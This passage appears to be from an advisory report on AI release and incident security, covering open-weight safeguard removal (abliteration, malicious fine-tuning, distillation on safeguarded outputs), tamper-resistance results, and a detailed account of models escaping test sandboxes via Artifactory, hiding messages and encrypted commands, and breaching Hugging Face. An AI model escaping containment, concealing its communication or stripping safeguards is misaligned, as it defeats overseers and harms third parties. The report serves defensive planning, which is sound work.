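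*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that closed models have the same weakness, because researchers have also used fine-tuning to remove the safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI offered only through its own service. That's true, but a company that runs the fine-tuning can inspect the training examples, delete the result and close the account. Amodei acknowledges a different problem with his proposal, which is that compulsory tests would have to apply worldwide, including in China. American rules alone would not have covered the release of K3.

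The letter's argument is most convincing where defenders can make repairs within days, as they often can with software, and Amodei's is most convincing elsewhere.

### Who bears the harm

Some consequences of a release affect the developer itself. Competitors can use its work for free, the weights may expose private training data, and attackers may practise on the open model before attacking a closed one.

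Most of the harm from serious misuse would fall on people other than the developer. In *Guardrails Under Test*, Hadley (2026) discusses terrorists' use of AI and the problem of abliterated models. Scams, malware and harassment also hurt people who never agreed to the release. Companies that build on the model can also be harmed, because they inherit its flaws. Tse and colleagues write that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards without the company noticing.

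Almost none of this would appear on Tarn's map, which traces the paths to Tarn's own assets. A release that looks safe for Tarn could still be a bad decision, so Tarn should assess harm to outsiders separately. Someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the release date should have the power to delay the release.

### A release procedure

For the small model, Tarn could work through these steps.

1. **Attack the model as a hostile user would.** In July 2025 OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for more safety tests. Its staff deliberately fine-tuned the model for malicious tasks, measured how dangerous it became, and released it after concluding that it wasn't substantially more dangerous than existing models. Tarn should do the same with several training settings, and keep training well past the point where the results first look good. It should also try abliteration and prefilling, since a model can resist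 one method and give in to another. The test ought to measure whether the model gives useful harmful help. A model that has merely stopped refusing may not know much.

2. **Compare it with what is already public.** If anyone can download a more capable model with no safeguards, Tarn's release adds little danger. This comparison has a flaw that Özcan and colleagues noticed in OpenAI's reasoning: the standard moves with every release. If each developer allows itself to be 3 per cent more dangerous than the best public model, ten releases in a row add up to about 34 per cent. Tarn therefore also needs a fixed limit that doesn't depend on what others do. Tse and colleagues recommend setting such limits lower for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a developer can't add safeguards later.

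3. **Try its weaknesses on the closed model.** Tarn should collect the attacks that beat the small model, run them on the main one, and improve the main model's defences before the release. Attackers will run the same test the day after.

4. **Release in stages.** Tarn can offer the model through its own service first, then give the weights to a few partners, and publish them last. Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K3, made the model available on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes published their first findings on 23 July, between the two dates. Eleven days is a short time to act on bad news, and a few weeks would be better. Tarn should also write down beforehand what result would stop the release, or the stages will be only a countdown.

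5. **Sign the files.** People can then tell Tarn's copy from an altered one.

6. **Name a contact for flaws.** The model's page should give an address that somebody reads, and a mailing list for corrections. Each correction should explain what was wrong and which versions have the fault, because the people who run the model will have to decide for themselves whether to update.

Few developers show that they have taken even the first step. Cisco reviewed technical reports in 2025 and found that Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft described measures against malicious fine-tuning, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't discuss safety or security.

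### Tamper-resistant training

Researchers have tried two main ways to train a model so that nobody can remove its safeguards afterwards. One makes harmful fine-tuning ineffective, for example by simulating a short attack during training and rewarding the model for resisting it. The other makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general abilities, so that an attacker ends up with a useless model.

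Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, tested what happens if the attacker trains for longer. They applied six defences to four open-weight models of seven or eight billion parameters, then fine-tuned each protected model at three learning rates (the size of the steps in training). Each run went through 9,000 harmful examples three times. The model became more harmful in all 72 runs. On Llama 3.1, at the highest learning rate, the protected models ended up almost exactly as harmful as the unprotected one.

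However, one defence kept the harmfulness of a model called Zephyr low throughout, and some attacks succeeded only by making the model less capable. A defence that makes an attack harder has some value, particularly against people with little money or skill. But the developer has to choose its defence before release, and the attacker can study it afterwards and decide how long to train. These attacks were also simple and were not adapted to each defence.

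*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* raises a more basic problem. If the harmful knowledge is still in the model, an attacker may get it out without any fine-tuning. The researchers propose training models to withstand abliteration as well as fine-tuning, which made both attacks less successful. Results from different papers are hard to compare because each uses its own attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) offers a common test, which its makers have run on 21 models with nine kinds of tampering. Tarn could use this test in the first step of its procedure, but shouldn't count on tamper-resistant training to make a dangerous model safe to publish.

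### Tiered release

Some researchers want options between fully open and fully closed release. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues propose that the more capable a model is, the more evidence of safety its developer should need before releasing it openly. The weights of some future models might go only to verified users for approved purposes. In *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, De Gregorio (2025) prefers to restrict particular abilities. A developer would publish most of the model but withhold, for example, a component that makes it good at writing exploits. He admits this is technically difficult.

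*Gradient Immunity* (2026) describes a related design, in which users can train most of the weights but a small part that matters for safety stays frozen or encrypted. The study leaves out attackers who delete, bypass or replace that part, because doing so takes much more effort than ordinary fine-tuning. Real attackers can make that effort if the model is valuable enough.

Weights given only to verified users are, like any shared secret, more likely to leak as more people hold them. If 200 organisations hold a copy and each has an independent 0.5 per cent chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 63 per cent. A leak makes the model public, probably without the tests or contact address that a planned release would have had. Verified access can still be worthwhile for a model that will be dangerous only temporarily. If defenders need six months to fix the flaws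 that a new model can find, a restricted release may give them most of that time.

### The Claude Code leak

Developers also publish material by accident. On 31 March 2026 Anthropic released version 2.1.88 of its coding assistant, Claude Code, on npm. VentureBeat (2026) reports that the package included a 59.8-megabyte source map, a file that links a finished program's compact code to the readable code programmers wrote. The map pointed to an archive in Anthropic's cloud storage that anyone could download without logging in. The archive held 513,000 lines of code in 1,906 files, including the instructions given to the model, 44 switches that turn features on and off, and the code that coordinates several agents.

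A security researcher, Chaofan Shou, noticed the leak within hours, and Anthropic withdrew the package. The company blamed "human error" in packaging. It was the second such leak in 13 months.

The leak exposed the product's design, but not Claude's weights. Competitors could study the design, and attackers could search it for flaws. A well-built program should remain secure when its code is public, as Kerckhoffs required of ciphers, but few companies would choose to test this through an unplanned leak.

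The cause was one missing line in a list of files to exclude. With such a list, any file that people forget to mention is published. A list of files to include is safer because a forgotten file stays private. For its client program, Tarn should have the pipeline unpack each finished package, compare the contents with that list, and stop the release if there is an extra file or a jump in size. A person then needs to review only stopped releases and changes to the list. Tarn should also try to open its storage links from a computer that isn't logged in, which would have revealed Anthropic's second mistake.

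### Credentials in public code

Engineers sometimes leave a key in code they publish, as someone at LiteLLM did in May. A scanner that runs on the engineer's computer can block the upload. If a key gets through anyway, the owner has to cancel it, then try it to confirm it no longer works. Deleting the file isn't enough, because code repositories keep old versions and strangers may already have copied the key.

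When a company opens a repository that was private for years, it can expose passwords that are gone from the current files but remain in the commit history. The company can scan the whole history before release or publish a fresh copy without it. The fresh copy is safer, but outside contributors lose the record of why the code looks as it does.

### Training methods in papers

Someone from outside the project should review papers and slides before release, because no scanner can recognise a valuable training method in them. The reviewer should have a short list of what the company wants to keep secret and check whether the paper's conclusion needs each detail. A paper on a new safety test, for instance, seldom needs the exact data mixture that made the model cheaper to train.

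If the detail is necessary, Tarn can delay publishing it. RAND cites a trend in which better methods halve the computing needed for the same result about every eight months. At that rate, a rival six months behind needs about 1.7 times as much computing. Any single paper accounts for only a little of that difference, so a long delay for every paper would harm Tarn's reputation and recruitment more than it helped. Talks need the same check as papers, because speakers often answer questions with details they left out of the slides.

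Security research needs a different decision about release because publishing it can give people a working attack. The *ContextualJailbreak* researchers kept their full collection of attacks private and shared it with the affected companies. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks on Qwen that hadn't worked on any closed model, and gave each participating company the data on its own models. This let other researchers study real examples without giving them a ready-made attack on the strongest models. Qwen's users got less protection because its weights are public and nobody can correct every copy.

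### Copying a model through its answers

Anyone can collect a large number of a closed model's answers and train another model to imitate them, a technique called distillation. The letter's signatories defend distillation as a common and legitimate way to improve models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, called this the letter's one surprise. The signatories distinguish distillation from "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models". Amodei says large-scale distillation lets Chinese developers get within a few months of the American leaders with fewer chips, though not overtake them, but he gives no measurements.

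Distillation can also transfer abilities that the original model's safeguards were supposed to control. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) describes how researchers asked a leading closed model harmless-looking questions in a scientific field such as chemistry, then fine-tuned abliterated open-weight models on the answers. The open models got better at harmful tasks in the same field. No single question gave the closed model a reason to refuse, so a filter that examines questions one at a time would have missed the attack.

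Tarn can limit how many answers each account gets, but that only slows a copier who has one account. At 1,000 answers a day, one account would need almost three years to collect a million answers, while a hundred accounts would need ten days. Tarn should therefore compare accounts and look for groups that share a payment card or network address, signed up in the same week, or work through subjects in a systematic order. Some of these groups will be universities or large customers, so Tarn should ask before closing any accounts. It can also withhold the model's written reasoning and exact probabilities, which make imitation easier, and offer them only to customers who explain why they need them.

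## Sharing warnings and handling incidents together

When a developer closes a group of accounts for copying its model, the copiers may move to a competitor. The competitor then has to discover the same group again, unless someone shares the payment card details and network addresses the group used. When a shared component fails, each organization likewise sees only part of what happened. After the TanStack attack, the project could examine its own pipeline and OpenAI could examine its two infected computers, but neither could tell from its own records who else had installed the malware.

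The best-documented joint response so far followed the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face. Hugging Face had a record of the intruder's commands and knew which credentials it had stolen, but not who was running it. OpenAI had records of its models' actions and written reasoning, but its staff didn't know that the models had attacked anybody. The models had escaped from OpenAI's isolated test machines through JFrog's Artifactory, a program OpenAI used to supply those machines with software packages.

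### How the two companies made the connection

This timeline comes from OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face's first notice and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent reach the internet without permission and use Artifactory as a message board |
| 27 June | An alert leads on-call staff to a hacking test, and they advise that it doesn't need to stop |
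| 5 July | OpenAI finds that an intruder has administrator powers over Artifactory, and takes it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | The models break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of Artifactory's credentials starts an investigation at OpenAI |
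| 20 July | The two companies connect their investigations |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face found the intrusion through a system that uses language models to sort security alerts, several of which together revealed the break-in. It is less clear how quickly the company responded. Hugging Face wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which means Monday at the earliest. *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, a Tom's Hardware article relaying The Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. That would be Wednesday at the earliest, but the last action investigators recovered was on Monday afternoon. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the weekend may have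 delayed its response.

The connection emerged from a routine request on 20 July, when OpenAI's staff asked Hugging Face to cancel Hugging Face credentials they had found among files that the models had stored with another company. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while dealing with its own intruder. Its investigators had also found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside storage account. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates OpenAI's earlier enquiry to 16 July, a day before the date in OpenAI's report.

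### What earlier contact could have changed

The "ten days" in the Tom's Hardware headline is the time between the intrusion and OpenAI's notice to Hugging Face. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the same day it connected the intrusion to its models, so nearly all of the delay came from OpenAI not noticing what its models had done.

Closer contact on 17 July would have come too late to protect Hugging Face, since the models had left by then. It could have helped OpenAI, because the models went on attacking OpenAI's network until 19 July, when they gained full control of a research cluster. If the two security teams had compared server names and stolen credentials on the 17th, OpenAI might have stopped the tests two days sooner. This assumes Hugging Face had already found the Artifactory name, which neither company has said.

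An earlier warning might have helped Hugging Face a little. According to OpenAI, on 26 May agents in a separate experiment used Hugging Face tokens that their owners had accidentally made public, and set up a relay on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI has found no link between this and the July intrusion. If OpenAI had noticed and reported the relay at the time, Hugging Face could have searched its site for other exposed tokens. In July the models found 14 working tokens in a public dataset on the site. Cancelling those would have slowed the models, though they might have found other accounts to use.

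The most important warnings were inside OpenAI. The leaders who handled the Artifactory break-in on 5 July didn't know about the message board that another team had seen in May. They treated the break-in as a fault to repair, and the tests were running again two days later. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signs could have led to a faster response. It also says its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitor using lessons from this incident.

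### Working out who did it

Hugging Face's investigators recovered logs from an outside machine that the agents had used, and matched them with their own server records. In the passage Schneier reprinted, they say they sorted the roughly 17,600 actions into about 6,280 groups. The agents had split up and encrypted many of their commands, and the investigators used open-weight models to decode most of them. The investigators also used AI agents to list the credentials the intruder had touched and to separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

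The logs showed what the intruder did much more clearly than who it was. In its first notice, Hugging Face suggested that the attacker was using either a commercial model with its safeguards broken or an unrestricted open-weight model, but both guesses were wrong. Dubach describes a later correction, on 30 July, about an outside app that the models had used as a base. The app used the name of CyberGym, a known academic test, but an unknown third party had set it up and added an entry point that the real CyberGym doesn't have. Blaming the test's makers because of the name would have been a mistake.

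An early notice should describe the intruder's behaviour and leave out guesses about its identity, because other companies can search their records for a server name or a stolen key without knowing who used it.

### Refusals that blocked the investigators

Hugging Face's first attempt at this analysis failed because the safety filters on commercial models couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the attack logs. Hugging Face then switched to the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from going to another company.

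Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it, but adds that this "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". In *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison (2026) thinks the restrictions may be making everyone less safe, because defenders obey them while attackers can use open-weight models with the restrictions removed.

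He is right about the investigators' position, but removing the filters for everyone would also help attackers who lack the skill or money to run a large open model. Exempting anyone who claims to be investigating an attack would be no better, since attackers can make the same claim, so the remaining option is to check who is asking.

AI providers have begun to give defenders access to less restricted models. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which gives vetted security teams models that refuse less security work. OpenAI also runs Patch the Planet, which gives open-source projects access to security models that it otherwise restricts, according to *How the security community found the PHP flaws but stumbled* (Krazit, 2026). Anthropic has a similar application process for security professionals.

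Vetted access helps only a company that applies before an attack. Tarn should apply now, then try the approved account on the logs from its last penetration test. It should also try those logs on an open-weight model it can run itself, in case the provider is offline, refuses anyway, or turns out to be the source of the attack. Tarn should cancel every credential in real logs before sending them to anyone.

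### Coordinated disclosure of flaws

In coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, and they agree on a date to publish the flaw and a fix together. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives makers 90 days to release a fix.

AI developers now find many flaws this way. OpenAI reported the flaw in Artifactory's login system to JFrog on 6 July, a day after it discovered the break-in, and later reported the other flaws its models had used. Willison counted eight flaws credited to OpenAI in the notes for one Artifactory release, so JFrog's other customers received eight fixes as a result of the incident.

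The process deals with flaws one at a time and provides little information about whoever is exploiting them. By 8 July the models were back on the internet through a different weakness in Artifactory. The process also needs a maker who can issue a fix, but a developer that has released a model's weights can't fix other people's copies.

### The Frontier Model Forum and information-sharing centres

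Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit, in 2023. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members, by then including Amazon and Meta, had signed an agreement to share information about dangerous capabilities, flaws in models and ways around their safeguards, and threats such as attempts to steal or misuse models. Members exchange this information in confidence, so outsiders can't judge how much they share or how quickly. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to exchange signs of large-scale distillation by Chinese companies.

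The six companies that signed the agreement in 2025 were all large developers. The victims and suppliers in 2026 included a model hub, a package-server maker, an inference provider and a testing firm, and the agreement doesn't put any of them in touch with one another.

Many industries have information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), through which members share signs of attacks. Banks have had one since 1999, and there is one for technology companies. Members mostly exchange things a computer can search for, such as hostile network addresses and hashes of malicious files. They label each report with a colour that limits who may see it, from red, for named recipients only, to clear, for anyone. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for an ISAC for AI. Existing centres are well suited to an attack like TanStack's, where a company needs little more than a list of bad package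 versions. They are less suited to reports of a model behaving strangely in a test, because there is no agreed format for describing such behaviour.

### Government channels

Government agencies issue public warnings, which can reach people who belong to none of these groups. They also bring companies together. CISA ran two exercises on AI incidents with companies in 2024, and in January 2025 it published a guide to what companies should report to it and how it would share that information.

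Some reports are compulsory. California's law SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Signatories to the EU's code of practice are expected to report a serious security breach involving their model within five days of learning of it. In the July incident, the five days would have started on the 20th, when OpenAI learned its models were involved, so the rule wouldn't have produced an earlier warning. These reports go to officials, who may not be free to share them with the other companies at risk.

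Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the police before it knew who was responsible. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it was unclear whether the company would withdraw its complaint after OpenAI came forward. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

### What holds companies back

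Competition law forbids rivals to coordinate on things like prices or release dates, and lawyers worry that a conversation about threats could stray into these topics. Bloomberg reported that uncertainty about the law was limiting what the three developers shared about distillation. For ordinary attack data, the worry is mostly unnecessary in the United States. The competition authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law, and a 2015 act protects companies that share signs of attacks for security purposes. Congress let that act lapse in the autumn of 2025 and revived it only temporarily, so a company should check that it is in force before relying on it.

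The law is less clear about warnings that describe a model's dangerous abilities. An attacker's network address is plainly a sign of an attack, but a developer that warns a rival that its next model can break into hardened networks also reveals what it is about to sell. If the two developers then agreed not to release such a model before the spring, they would be coordinating release dates, even if safety was their only reason.

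Liability is harder to deal with. What a company tells its partners in the first days of an incident may come up in a lawsuit, and early statements are often wrong. OpenAI's outside experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, worked partly for its lawyers. American companies often arrange investigations this way because it can keep findings out of court, but it also gives the lawyers a say in what the engineers may share. OpenAI did publish a long technical report, five weeks after its first announcement.

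Rivalry gives companies another reason to stay quiet, since a company that warns others admits a failure that competitors' sales staff can use against it. OpenAI still learned of Anthropic's test incidents within days, because both companies used the same tester, Irregular. For most pairs of companies, a contract is the easiest way to create a similar link between them.

### When a warning leaks

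A warning can also help attackers, as the makers of PHP found in October 2026. PHP is the programming language behind about 70 per cent of websites. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes two related flaws that, under certain conditions, let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. To exploit one of them, the attacker made a request hit PHP's memory limit at a specific moment, which left incomplete data that PHP later treated as valid.

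Delay had already made the problem worse. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that one of the flaws was found in a 2024 audit. At the time, nobody knew how to use it to run code, every proposed fix risked breaking something, and work on it repeatedly stalled. In August 2026, researchers at the security company Calif, working through Patch the Planet, showed that the flaw was dangerous.

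The PHP team prepared fixes in secret with close to 100 companies that distribute or host PHP. This arrangement, called an embargo, gives them all time to prepare before attackers can study the fixes.

| Date in October | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 | A researcher tells the software supplier Chainguard that something is coming, and Chainguard finds a flaw itself that night |
| 17 | Amazon records an attempt to exploit the flaws |
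| 20 | A user of the forum Hacker News posts the flaws' catalogue numbers, their severity and the versions affected |
| 21, 07:41 UTC | Chainguard publishes fixed copies of PHP |
| 21, 14:00 UTC | The PHP team releases the official fixes |

The forum user hadn't known about the embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. The post revealed that PHP had contained a severe flaw since PHP 5, which was enough for attackers to start searching for it, even though the post didn't explain how the flaws worked. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, says the leak made the PHP team release the fix a day early. But Poireault (2026), in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*, says the release had always been planned for 21 October. The post gave the date as 22 October, which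 fits Barnes's version.

Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended his early release by saying that his company had found the flaw in one night with a simple prompt to an AI model, that much of the news was already public, and that other companies had confirmed attacks. Nils Adermann of the PHP Foundation replied that people had only been probing and that nobody had reported a working attack. Barnes sides with Adermann because somebody is always probing, so no embargo could last if probing justified early release.

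Lorenc's strongest point is that his company found the flaw easily. An embargo protects people only while attackers can't find the flaw themselves, and Amazon's record suggests that someone outside the group may have found it three days before the forum post. But that is a reason to shorten the embargo for everyone, rather than for one company to release early. By releasing its fix before the others, Chainguard gave attackers about six hours to study it while other distributors were still packaging theirs.

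The damage was smaller than many people feared. Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) reports mass activity soon after the fixes came out, but Whittaker's *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (2026) concluded at the end of the month that defenders had largely averted a wave of break-ins. Organisations took hundreds of websites offline as a precaution, and in December Irei's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) was still asking whether the industry had overreacted. The leak may even have helped some operators, because warnings from Britain's NCSC and the EU's computer emergency team gave them a day to prepare.

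Some operators still weren't ready. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that they spent the day working out whether they ran PHP and where to get the fix. A company with an up-to-date inventory can tell within minutes whether it runs PHP.

The early notice should give the product, the time of the release and how urgent it is. Catalogue numbers and affected versions can wait for the fix. Everyone in the group should also agree beforehand what would end the embargo early and who decides. "Evidence of exploitation" was too vague a condition, since Lorenc and Adermann looked at the same reports and disagreed about whether they counted.

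### A joint incident plan

Tarn can agree on a short plan with each company that holds its weights, data or keys, even though it can't reform competition law. The plan with the inference provider might have five parts.

1. **Named contacts.** Each company names two people who can be reached at any hour and have the authority to shut a system down. When OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face on 17 July, it wrote as a customer worried about its data. A call between security teams might have led them to compare evidence. The contacts should use phones, since the July intruder also obtained credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging. Whoever receives a call should ring back on the number in the plan, in case the caller is an impostor.

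2. **A way to revoke each other's keys.** If the provider finds one of Tarn's keys in the wrong place, it shouldn't have to wait for Tarn's engineers to wake up. Tarn can run a small service that cancels any Tarn key sent to it, and the provider can do the same. A prankster would need a working key to abuse this, and someone with a working key could do far worse than cancel it. A mistaken cancellation will still interrupt service, so both companies need to be able to issue a replacement in minutes.

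3. **Logs in usable form.** Both companies should record times in UTC, note which key performed each action, and keep the logs where an intruder with administrator powers can't delete them. A year is a sensible period. OpenAI traced its agents' first file in Artifactory to 20 April, 91 days before it connected the two investigations, so a company that deleted logs after 90 days would just have lost it. The companies can also compare stolen keys without revealing them, by exchanging the keys' hashes. If two hashes match, both have found the same key. This is safe for long random keys but not for ordinary passwords, which someone could guess and hash.

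4. **Agreed notice times.** OpenAI now aims to notify its own staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour by a model, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem in another 30. An hour is therefore a reasonable limit for telling a partner. Fireworks took three days to warn Uber.

| Event | Notice | What to include |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious use of a key the other company issued | 1 hour | The key's hash, the times and the network addresses |
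| An intruder on a machine that can reach the other company's data | 1 hour, by phone | Which machine, and everything it could reach |
| An unfixed flaw in software both companies run | 24 hours, to the named contacts only | How to reduce the risk, and who else knows |
| New findings | Daily until the investigation ends | Corrections to earlier notices |

The contract should say that a notice isn't an admission of fault and that the recipient may pass the technical details to other likely victims. Lawyers can settle these terms much faster before an attack than during one. Some warnings will be false alarms. If Tarn gets two a week, or about a hundred a year, the companies should switch to automatic messages for the least serious warnings.

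5. **A rehearsal.** Twice a year, the provider can pretend to find a Tarn key on a public website. The staff time how long it takes to reach somebody, cancel the key, confirm that it no longer works, and find every log entry in which it appears. One of the rehearsals should start late on a Saturday night, with the provider's first contact under instructions not to answer the phone.
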